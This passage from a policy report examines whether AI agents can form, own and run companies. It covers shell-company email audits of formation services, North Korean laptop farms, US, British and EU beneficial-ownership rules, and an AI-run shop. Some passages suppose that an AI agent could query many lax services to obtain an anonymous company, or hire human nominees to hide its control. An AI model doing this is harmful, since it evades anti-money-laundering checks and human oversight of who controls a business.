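Other services have a similar design. Labasky's *Clawprint* offers an add-on that lets an AI agent set up a Wyoming LLC. A human "sponsor" is the legal owner, supplies a Social Security number and passes the identity check. ClawHub, the directory that hosts the add-on, has flagged it as suspicious, which is a reason to be careful about giving it that number. According to Meow's post on the ten-minute account, the established formation services Stripe Atlas, Doola, Firstbase and Clerky now have interfaces that AI agents can use. Software that fills in the forms may therefore soon be common in the industry.

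As of December 2026, no better-documented claim of a company without a human behind it seems to have followed Manfred, and neither the IRS nor any bank appears to have responded to it publicly. In practice, banks have continued to require a human customer. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* observes that the tedious paperwork of opening an account used to ensure that a person stood behind the money. Meow has made the process much less tedious but still checks the customer's identity.

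In July, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the founder of the AI company Norm Ai, argued in *Fortune* for giving AI agents a legal form instead of prohibiting them (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Rentier Digital reports, however, that Ohio is working on a law to deny AI systems legal personhood. Such a law would not necessarily affect Aineko LLC, because the legal person Ohio registered is the company, not Manfred.

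## Do company formation services check who their customers are?

Meow and Naïve verify a human's identity before they file anything, but many ordinary formation services have been less careful. Political scientists tested these services by emailing them while posing as customers. In the largest test, 22% of replies offered to form a company without asking for any identity document, and services in rich countries were laxer than those in tax havens. The most recent emails date from 2020 and 2021, and none of the experiments involved an AI agent.

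The rule they were testing comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards, which require governments to be able to find the beneficial owner of any company. Formation services, which the FATF calls corporate service providers, must establish who their customers are. Each country has to impose that duty through its own law, and many countries, including the United States, did not regulate formation services at all when the experiments began. Few company registers recorded beneficial owners then, so the police often had to rely on the formation service, which had no proof of identity to give them if it had never asked for a passport.

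### Sharman's 2010 audit

The political scientist Jason Sharman published the earliest of these tests in 2010. He emailed 54 formation services in 22 countries under his own name, presenting himself as a consultant who wanted confidentiality and low taxes. Of the 45 that gave usable replies, 28 asked for official identification, usually a notarised copy of a passport. The other 17 asked for only a credit card and a delivery address.

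Among the services that replied, 13 of the 17 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, waived the identity check, including all four in the United States. Only 4 of the 28 offshore services waived it, although policymakers had generally treated tax havens as the weak point.

Bank accounts were harder to get than companies. When Sharman asked the 17 lax services for a company with an account, 12 required notarised documents. One American service offered to apply for the EIN using its own employees' Social Security numbers, but Wyoming changed its law before he could buy the package.

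Sharman also completed three purchases. An English company cost £515.95 and took 45 minutes of form-filling. For a Seychelles company, a bank in Cyprus demanded a notarised passport copy, a bank reference, a utility bill and a long questionnaire. Opening an account for a Nevada corporation was much easier. One of the five largest American banks gave it an online account after receiving an unnotarised scan of Sharman's driving licence, which showed an old address. He also opened an account at a bank that claimed to have a Somali licence. It may have been a scam, because his transfers in always succeeded and his transfers out always failed.

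Fifty-four services is a small sample, and the four American ones are too few to represent the United States. But Sharman mostly contacted large firms that advertise, which are probably more careful than those that find customers through private referrals. In 2012, an American radio journalist repeated the exercise with a firm in Belize, which checked the journalist's identity, and one in Delaware, which didn't, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

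### Global Shell Games

Sharman then ran the test on a much larger scale with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. In *Global Shell Games*, they report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation services in 182 countries. Nobody keeps a complete list of such services, so the researchers searched Google for them country by country. They ran one experiment on 1,722 American firms, many of them law firms, and another on firms in other countries plus 63 American firms.

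The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants. Each wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the business confidential, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the service required. The rest of the email varied, and the researchers chose at random which version each service received. In the neutral version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the neutral consultant but mentioned the FATF's rule, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the versions were assigned at random, a large difference between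 the replies to two versions is probably due to the emails themselves.

Two people coded every reply independently, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. A service complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. It complied partly if it accepted weaker proof, such as an ordinary scan, which is easier to fake. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any identity document. The researchers counted refusals and non-replies separately.

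In about 25% of all replies, the service demanded certified documents. In 26% it accepted weaker proof, in 22% it required none, and in the remaining 27% it refused the business. The study's headline figure, that services did not ask for proper identification in 48% of replies, combines the replies that accepted weaker proof with those that required none.

The share of replies can mislead, because a customer doesn't know in advance who will reply. Findley and his co-authors also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of services a customer would have to approach to get one offer with no identity check. It is one divided by the share of all approaches that end in such an offer, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20. The count was about 12 in the international sample and 11 in the American one.

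The ranking of countries confirmed Sharman's earlier result. The count was 25.2 for tax havens, 12 for developing countries and 7.8 for rich ones, so an untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. No service in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Untraceable companies were easier to get from specialist formation services in the United States than from services in any other country except Kenya, and Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the worst states. Only ten American replies asked for certified documents.

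More than three-quarters of the emails in the American sample, however, received no answer. If firms had stayed silent because they found the customer suspicious, the system would be working better than the other figures suggest. To test this, the researchers emailed the silent firms as a new consultant, asking only whether they were still in business and helping customers. Over 90% ignored that email too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

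### Risky customers, extra payment and the law

Under the FATF's "risk-based approach", a service should check more suspicious customers more carefully. The table shows the results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Offer with no identity check | Demand for certified documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
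| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Mention of the FATF's rule | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Mention of the rule and penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offer of extra payment | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

The corruption signal barely changed the number of anonymous companies on offer. The terrorism signal reduced it by more than a third, but the customer would still have obtained one after about 18 attempts. In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that both signals also made services less likely to demand certified documents, a result they find alarming.

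Much of that drop comes from services that stopped replying, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. Among the services that did reply, 34% demanded certified documents from the neutral customer, 33% from the customer who posed a corruption risk and 37% from the one who posed a terrorism risk. These comparisons are rougher than the ones in the table, because the services that answer a suspicious email may differ from those that answer an innocent one. The percentages suggest that services mostly handled a suspicious customer by ignoring him, and that those that did reply treated him much like anyone else.

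Offering extra payment had a clearer effect. Demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of emails, and from 34% to 28% of replies. Offers with no check didn't rise, so the most likely explanation is that some services settled for weaker proof. *Global Shell Games* calls the fall precipitous in its summary, which seems too strong for a drop of less than five percentage points across all emails.

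Telling services about the international rule had no significant effect. In the American sample, mentioning that the IRS enforced disclosure cut anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary for a network of researchers who run such experiments, calls this a significant increase in compliance. That is true only if not replying counts as compliance, because services demanded certified documents in response to three of the 829 neutral emails and two of the 553 that mentioned the IRS, about 0.4% in each case.

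*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at whether the law matters, using emails to 1,639 services in 176 countries. Its figures overlap so much with those above that they seem to come from the same round of emails, so it is not independent confirmation. Its most useful addition is a comparison between types of country. Services in tax havens demanded certified documents in response to 36.5% of emails, compared with under 14% in OECD countries and 9.6% in developing ones.

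Services in tax havens also reacted most to what the customer said about the law. When the customer appealed to proper behaviour, refusals there rose from 5.7% to 14.5%. When he mentioned penalties, demands for certified documents fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, apparently because many careful services stopped replying. Services in OECD countries showed no significant reaction to any of the messages. Allred and his co-authors suggest that small havens depend on the formation business and fear an international blacklist, while rich countries, which wrote the rules, face less pressure to follow them.

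Ignorance may be part of the explanation, since a later survey found that roughly 70% of firms did not know the global standards. But telling firms about the rule changed fewer of their answers than would be expected if ignorance were the main cause. A country's official grades were also a poor guide to how its formation services behaved. The FATF's grade for the rule on beneficial ownership accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

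### Did stricter rules help?

Governments tightened their rules considerably after the first emails were sent, especially in 2012 and 2013. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the first round, which it dates to 2010–11, with about 5,400 new emails sent in 2020 and 2021.

| Outcome, as a share of emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
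| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identity check | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Some identification, not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

Demands for certified documents fell by almost half, and the average number of approaches needed for an anonymous offer fell from 11 to 10. The paper concludes that checks had not improved and may have worsened. The first conclusion is safer, because refusals rose by as much as demands for certified documents fell, so the share of emails that met one or the other stayed at about 20%. Some services may have decided that refusing foreign strangers was simpler than checking them.

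The two rounds also covered different firms, because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. Some firms had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. These differences could easily account for a change of one percentage point, but the lack of visible improvement after a decade of reform is harder to explain that way.

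Rules may still help. The same researchers scored countries on their laws against financial secrecy in 2010 and found that services in stricter countries did check more, though the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The United States was the most important exception, as its services performed far worse than its laws would suggest. *Global Shell Games* also mentions several countries that regulate formation services and had near-perfect records. Checking seems to depend on whether anyone supervises the services. Public registers of owners, the main reform of the decade, usually relied on owners to declare themselves without proof, so they gave formation services little reason to ask for a passport.

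### Banks

A company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers turned to banks next. They formed 12 real companies and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some companies came from places with a reputation for secrecy, corruption or terrorism, and others from places such as Australia and New Zealand. The researchers also varied each company's stated annual revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million.

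*Banking bad?* (2024), by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, found that banks barely distinguished between risky and safe companies, although they more often ignored or refused those that posed a terrorism risk. The money on offer made almost as little difference, which would be odd if greed explained lax checks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks may follow routines, accepting or rejecting strangers without much investigation of either the danger or the profit. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not specify that the documents must identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any representative of the company might have been enough. Formation services and other intermediaries were even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

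### What applies to an AI agent

An AI agent could have written any of the emails in these experiments. The researchers used fictitious consultants and corresponded only by email, which industry experts had told them was the usual way to buy a company. A formation service that never asks for identification cannot tell whether its customer is the person named in the emails, a criminal using that person's name or a piece of software.

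An AI agent could also keep trying more easily than a person could. Ten approaches might take a person an afternoon, and a customer who needed 25 might give up, but an agent could contact every service on the researchers' list. The low rate of anonymous offers and the high rate of non-response among American firms would therefore give less protection against an agent than against a human customer.

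An offer to form a company does not prove that the service would have gone on to form it. In *Global Shell Games*, the researchers ended the correspondence once a service had stated its requirements. They bought no companies, partly because signing legal documents in invented names would have been a crime. Allred and his co-authors are confident that completing the purchases would not have changed the results. None of the 45 services in Sharman's audit changed its requirements before the end of the process, and services have a commercial reason to ask for every document at the start.

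That is a good argument about identity documents but a weaker one about AI agents. Sharman was a real person with a credit card and a driving licence, and he could sign his own name. An AI agent would need somebody's means of payment and, for the certificate, a signature that the law could attribute to a person or a company. The card might be traceable to a human even if the formation service never asked for a passport. The experiments also didn't involve the IRS, which asks for a natural person as the responsible party, or test whether an application would lead to an open bank account.

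The rates may be out of date as well, since Delaware now makes registered agents take steps to verify their customers. The services that market themselves to AI agents seem stricter than many of those in the experiments, perhaps because a bank or another regulated firm is usually involved. Nobody appears to have repeated the email experiments with an AI agent as the declared customer, so it is unknown how many services would accept one.

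Neither the experiments nor the law rules out a human stand-in. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman based on thousands of similar requests, examines how criminals can use nominees to hide who controls a shell company. A nominee can supply a genuine passport, and a service that checks it will identify the nominee rather than whoever controls the company.

### North Korea's remote workers

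North Korea has used human helpers in this way to place IT workers in American companies. The workers live abroad and apply for remote jobs under stolen or purchased American identities. Their employers post laptops to an American house, known as a laptop farm, where a helper keeps them running so that the workers appear to be in the country. The workers' salaries help fund the North Korean government.

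On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Federal agents had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas the month before. Prosecutors accuse the two arrested Americans of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026). The victims included healthcare and cybersecurity firms, which might be expected to check more carefully than most.

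Much of the indictment concerns a third American, who prosecutors say ran a shell company that helped carry out the scheme. They did not charge him, and the department did not explain why. In an earlier case that the department announced in June 2025, prosecutors accused helpers in the United States of creating shell companies with websites and financial accounts so that the overseas workers would seem to work for a legitimate American business.

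These are mostly allegations, and the operators were humans rather than software, but they faced nearly the same obstacles as an AI agent would. They could do the work from anywhere, but they lacked an American identity, a physical address, and someone to receive a parcel or answer to a bank. They got these by paying people to provide them or by stealing identities. An AI agent with money could try to hire the same kind of help, and the helper might not know or care who was giving the instructions.

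The police can also reach the helpers more easily than anyone else in such a scheme. The 14 defendants include several Chinese and North Korean nationals, but the two people arrested were both Americans.

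## Who has to disclose the owners of a company?

Hardly any American company has to tell the federal government who owns it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that covered about 32 million companies, but the Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. An American company now has to name its owner mainly when it opens a bank account. Britain and the European Union still require companies to report their owners to a register. All these rules are meant to identify a human being, so none would reveal that an AI agent makes a company's decisions.

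A beneficial-ownership report has to identify the people who own a company, even if they own it through other companies. If Ruth's LLC belonged to a Nevada corporation that she owned, the report would have to name Ruth.

### What the Corporate Transparency Act required

Congress enacted the American disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, became responsible for collecting the ownership reports. Police could search its database, and banks could do so with a customer's consent, but the public could not.

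FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) set the detailed rules. A company had to identify its beneficial owners and, if it was formed in 2024 or later, the people who filed its formation papers, known as company applicants. For each person, it had to give a name, date of birth and address, plus the number and an image of an identity document such as a passport.

An individual was a beneficial owner if they owned or controlled at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, or if they exercised "substantial control" over it, which required no ownership. The substantial control test covered senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions, such as selling the company's main assets. It also included a catch-all for any other form of substantial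 control.

The law contained 23 exemptions, as Transparency International U.S. (2025) noted in its comments to FinCEN. Many covered businesses the government already supervised, such as banks and listed companies. Another covered large operating companies with an American office, more than $5 million in annual sales and more than 20 full-time employees in the United States. A company that used AI agents instead of staff could not have qualified for that exemption, whatever its sales.

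Because companies had to name their applicants, someone had to be identified as the applicant even when software filed the papers. Under FinCEN's guidance, a customer who used an automated website to form their own company was the applicant, and the website's staff were not if they took no direct part in the filing. By the same reasoning, Ruth would presumably have been the applicant if she had told an AI agent to file her certificate.

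### How reporting ended for American companies

The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024, and companies that already existed had a year to file. According to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide on 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, in *Texas Top Cop Shop*. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 23 January 2025, but a similar order from another Texas court stayed in force until 18 February. Courts in Alabama and Michigan also ruled against the law, though their orders protected only the parties to those cases.

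FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March 2025. Before that date, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies. On 26 March, FinCEN issued an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. The rule removed all domestic companies from the definition of a "reporting company" and let foreign companies leave their American owners out of their reports.

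On 16 December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Alabama decision. It held that the law regulates economic activity with a substantial effect on interstate commerce and doesn't authorise unreasonable searches, according to Law360's *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. The ruling made little difference, because the companies that had sued no longer had to report anything.

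FinCEN announced its final rule on 11 August 2026, and the rule took effect on 14 August. It kept the interim exemptions and added some smaller ones. For example, foreign companies no longer have to name an American who helped them register.

*FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of companies covered by the original rule at about 32 million and the number still covered at about 20,000. The second figure comes from the interim rule and refers to foreign companies that had not already filed in 2024. FinCEN expected another 5,000 or so to register each year. It also described 20,000 as 0.6% of the original total, but the correct share is about 0.06%.

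Only companies formed under foreign law that register to do business in an American state must still report their beneficial owners. They have 30 days to do so, and they do not have to report owners who are "U.S. persons".

Whether a company must report its owners therefore depends on where it was formed. Suppose Ruth were an Irish citizen living in Dublin. If she formed an Irish company and registered it in Ohio, the company would have to report her ownership to FinCEN, but an Ohio LLC running the same shop would not.

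The final rule may also have taken effect too early. A major federal rule normally cannot take effect for 60 days, so that Congress can review it. FinCEN claimed an exception, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the exception did not apply. The 60 days ended in mid-October, so this probably matters little now.

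### The case for the exemption

The law lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies after finding that their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" against crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, and both did.

Cost was the main reason. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their first reports in the first year, and it calculated that the interim rule would save businesses about $9 billion a year. It also reasoned that most affected companies were small, lawful businesses owned by American taxpayers, and that banks would still ask their customers about ownership. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare law-abiding owners a burden "without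 compromising our national security".

Supporters also wanted to protect privacy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Treasury to End Dragnet Data Collection Under the Corporate Transparency Act* welcomes the rule as a limit on a law with "potential for a lot of abuse". The database held home addresses and identity documents for millions of people not suspected of a crime, and a leak could have harmed them.

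The cost argument is weaker for a business like Ruth's than the $21.7 billion total suggests. FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would need 90 minutes and about $82 to prepare its first report, while a complex one would need almost 11 hours and might spend nearly $2,600. The total averages roughly $670 per company, so much of it comes from companies with complicated ownership, whose owners are also the hardest to trace by other means.

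### The critics' case

FinCEN gave much less evidence about how useful the reports were. It acknowledged that it had not yet been able to estimate the value of the lost information quantitatively. A 2022 Treasury risk assessment had listed the lack of timely access to ownership information as a key weakness in the country's defences against money laundering. The finding that domestic reports "would not be highly useful" therefore rests on a new judgement about costs and benefits, made without measuring the benefits.

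The reports were meant to help investigators trace the few small companies that are unlawful. Knowing that most are lawful doesn't help much with this, because a criminal's LLC looks the same from the outside as a lawful one.

CREW (2025), a group that campaigns on government ethics, argues that the government cannot know which American companies are shells for foreigners unless it asks all of them who owns them, and that exempting domestic companies may encourage foreign criminals to form them. The interim rule's own evidence supports this argument. To show that foreign companies are riskier, the rule cites exemptions in the original law that Congress denied to companies with any foreign owner. Those provisions suggest that Congress was worried about foreign ownership, and a Delaware LLC can have a foreign owner as easily as an Irish company can.

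If the people accused of helping North Korea's remote workers formed their shell companies in an American state, those companies would not currently have to disclose their owners.

*Just the FACTs* (2026), from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, calls the final rule "an unlegislated repeal of the statute". The objection is legal as well as political, and it has since reached court.

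Even at full strength, the law would have had a large gap, because it relied on owners to tell the truth. A criminal who formed a company with a stolen passport could have used the same passport in the report. But lying in the report was a crime, so prosecutors would have had a fairly simple charge to bring when they couldn't prove money laundering.

### Could reporting return?

The Corporate Transparency Act is still law. The Treasury exempted American companies by regulation, so a later administration could probably withdraw the exemption the same way and require them to report again. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says the exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies.

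The courts could act first. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury and FinCEN in a federal court in Oregon. California announced its part in the case in *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration for Rolling Back Financial Crime Enforcement* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), the states argue that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies covered amounts to repealing the law. The Treasury responds that the law lets the Secretary exempt classes of companies.

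Both sides have a reasonable argument. The statute does not limit the size of an exempt class. But a power to make exceptions normally implies that some of the rule will remain, and it would be strange for Congress to write a detailed reporting law with 23 exemptions and also let the Secretary exempt almost everyone else.

Other states want the law itself struck down. Twenty-six states support a challenge to the Act, which they regard as a federal intrusion into matters that states traditionally control, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*. In April 2026, the challengers in the Alabama case asked the Supreme Court to hear it, according to the court's docket for *No. 25-1201* (2026). The court's term ended in the summer without a decision on whether to take that case or another like it,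 according to Leddy in *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. If the court held the Act unconstitutional, a future Treasury could not restore reporting without a new law.

FinCEN's plan to erase the data it has already collected would be much harder to undo. It intends to delete information about domestic companies and about any individual it reasonably believes to be a U.S. person, for example because the person supplied an American passport or driving licence. These individuals include owners, applicants and people who registered for a FinCEN identification number. According to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026), FinCEN plans to do this only once, and will keep any such information in filings made after 10 February 2027. It won't confirm individual deletions, but it will post a notice when it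 has finished.

The Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company closes. The states cite federal retention rules in asking the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started. If the deletion goes ahead and a later administration restores the reporting requirement, millions of companies would have to file again, and the record of who owned them in 2024 would be gone.

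### What banks and states still ask

FinCEN's customer due diligence rule, which has applied since 2018, remains in force after these changes. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing it, such as its chief executive or managing member. The bank must then verify these people's identities. It can usually accept the company's word about who owns and controls it, unless the bank knows something that casts doubt on the answer.

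Ownership checks by banks are only a partial substitute for a register. A company that never opens an account avoids them. If it does open one, the bank keeps the information, so an investigator has to find out which bank to ask. The 2022 rule would also have required companies to report everyone with substantial control, while a bank has to identify only one such person.

FinCEN has already eased the rule somewhat. Under an order it issued in February 2026, a bank no longer has to identify the owners again every time an existing customer opens another account, unless the bank has reason to doubt what it was told. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), which FinCEN published that April, proposes changes to the wider programmes that financial institutions run to prevent money laundering.

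More changes are likely, because the Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule to fit the reporting rule. Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN has said it will return to this task. Congress expected banks to check what customers told them against the federal database, but the database will soon have no ownership information on American companies. Yet one reason the Treasury gave for calling the database unnecessary was that banks already ask companies who owns them.

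New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The act uses the federal law's definitions, so it became narrower when the Treasury narrowed them. It therefore covers only LLCs from outside the United States that register in the state (Troutman 2026). State legislators passed a bill to restore its original scope, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The District of Columbia requires companies that register there to name anyone who owns more than 10% of the company, as well as some of the people who control it.

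### Britain's public register

Since 2016, Britain has required most companies to identify their "people with significant control" in a register that anyone can search online for free. A person qualifies by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board, or otherwise having significant influence or control over the company. The register also shows which of these conditions each person meets.

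For years, Companies House, the government body that keeps the register, published what companies told it without checking the identities of the people they named, which made it easy to file false entries. Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which gave Companies House the power to question and reject information.

Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before joining a board, and people with significant control must also verify theirs. Those already on the register had deadlines spread over roughly the following year. Most people can use a government app or website, which compares them with a passport or another identity document. They can also go through an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Each person receives a code that links them to every company they direct or control.

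British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. An AI agent could prepare the application, but the company can't exist until a person has passed the check and agreed to be a director. The check shows that this person exists, but not whether they will make any of the company's decisions, so a nominee could pass it.

### The European Union's restricted registers

Every EU country has to keep a register of beneficial owners. A 2018 directive opened these registers to the general public, but on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that part down in two cases from Luxembourg. The court held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards.

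A directive passed in 2024 gives access to ownership information to police, tax authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest" in preventing financial crime, including journalists and campaign groups working on the subject. A curious customer of Ruth's shop would probably not qualify.

From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will apply directly in every member country and make the definition of an owner uniform. An owner will be anyone who holds 25% or more of a company or controls it by other means. Britain's threshold is more than 25%. For a company with four equal owners, the EU will therefore require all four names, while Britain requires none of them unless one has control in some other way.

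The regulation also applies to some companies formed outside the EU. For example, if Ruth's Delaware LLC bought a building in France, it would have to report her as its owner to a European register, although it doesn't have to report her in the United States.

### The international standard

These rules all come from Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force, whose identity rule the shell-company experiments tested. Under the recommendation, each country should make sure that its authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about the beneficial owners of companies. Since a revision in 2022, the Task Force has asked countries to combine several methods. Companies should know their own owners, and a public body should hold the information unless the country has another mechanism that works as efficiently. The standard doesn't require the information to be public.

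The Task Force rated the United States non-compliant with this recommendation in 2016 and raised the rating to "largely compliant" in 2024, mainly because of the Corporate Transparency Act. The government has since withdrawn most of what earned the better rating, so it will have to argue that banks' checks on their customers and tax records are an adequate alternative. The Task Force can criticise a country and monitor it more closely, but it can't make a country change its law.

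### Ruth's company under each set of rules

The table covers two hypothetical companies in which an AI agent makes every decision. Ruth owns all of the first, and five friends own 20% each of the second. For Britain and the EU, the table assumes a private limited company, the nearest local equivalent of an LLC.

| Rules | Ruth owns 100% | Five friends own 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| US federal reporting, as first applied | Ruth | Anyone with substantial control; FinCEN expected at least one name |
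| US federal reporting now | Nobody | Nobody |
| US bank | Ruth, as owner and probably as the person in control | One human in control; no owners |
| Britain | Ruth, and at least one human director | A statement that nobody qualifies, and at least one human director |
| EU from July 2027 | Ruth | A statement that nobody qualifies, and the human senior managers |

Ruth clearly qualifies through ownership under every rule that still applies to her, however little she does. The AI agent can't qualify, whatever work it does, because the definitions refer to an "individual" or a "natural person". An official who looked up the company would see the same entry whether Ruth chose every camera herself or had not logged in for a year.

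The tests of control are harder to apply when someone other than the owner maintains the software. Suppose Ruth hires a contractor, Lena, who writes the AI agent's instructions and can change them at any time. Lena owns no part of the company, but she could make the shop stop selling cameras tomorrow. Under the 2022 American rule, she might well have counted as having substantial influence over important decisions. Under Britain's guidance, a founder with few shares can count if the other shareholders almost always follow the founder's recommendations. The guidance also excludes ordinary suppliers and professional advisers, so the company that sells the AI model would rarely count, but Lena's case is less clear.

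No regulator appears to have published guidance on this. The most sensible approach is probably to identify the humans who can replace the AI agent, change its goals or overrule it. They control the company even if they rarely use these powers, just as a majority shareholder remains in control while a hired manager runs the business.

The Corporate Transparency Act doesn't treat a nominee as a beneficial owner if they act on behalf of "another individual", because the company should report that other person instead. An AI agent is not an individual, so read literally, the exclusion would not apply to a manager who signed whatever an AI agent told her to sign, unless the agent itself acted for a human. The company would have had to report her as a senior officer. That is reasonable, since she could refuse to sign, but investigators would get the name of someone who may know almost nothing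 about the business.

### When no individual qualifies

Ownership rules usually have a fallback for companies whose shares are widely spread. Under the Task Force's standard, a bank looks first for people with a controlling share, then for people who control the company by other means. If it finds nobody, it identifies the person serving as the company's senior managing official.

Britain and the EU handle the five friends' company similarly. In Britain, it must state on the register that it has no person with significant control, but it still needs a named and verified director. Under the EU regulation, it must explain why it could identify no beneficial owner and give the details of its senior managers. The regulation does not treat those managers as beneficial owners, so a reader can at least see that the company looked for an owner and found none.

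A company can leave the space for owners empty on the American bank form, but it must always name one human who has significant responsibility for running it. If the AI agent really runs the company, the friends have to choose one of themselves, and the bank will record the choice as if it were an ordinary appointment. In its guidance on the 2022 rule, FinCEN also expected every company to have at least one individual with substantial control.

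All these fallbacks assume that a human holds the most senior position. If a company also had no owners left, and no human could direct or replace the software, it could not truthfully name anyone. In Britain it would be breaking the law on directors. An American company would not have to file anything with FinCEN, and might not have to say who owns or controls it until it applied for a tax number or a bank account.

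## Can a company run by software sign contracts, lease space and employ people?

A company can do all three, and an AI agent can make most of the decisions. For more than 25 years, American law has allowed contracts that no human reads. Leasing space is harder, because landlords usually want somebody with money to guarantee a new company's lease. Employing people is harder still, because an employer has to examine identity documents, sign tax returns and keep the workplace safe.

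The best-documented case is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the company gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate card and told it to open a shop for under $100,000 and turn a profit. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that Luna was still the manager in December, by then running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Press reports mention no separate company for the shop, so Andon Labs is presumably the legal party to Luna's deals.

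### Contracts that no human reads

Most American law on this question comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to copy. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the drafters' official comments treat it as a tool of whoever uses it.

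*Automated transaction*, the West Virginia Legislature's version of Section 14 of the Act, covers two situations. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a human, for example when the human does something she knows will make the software complete the deal.

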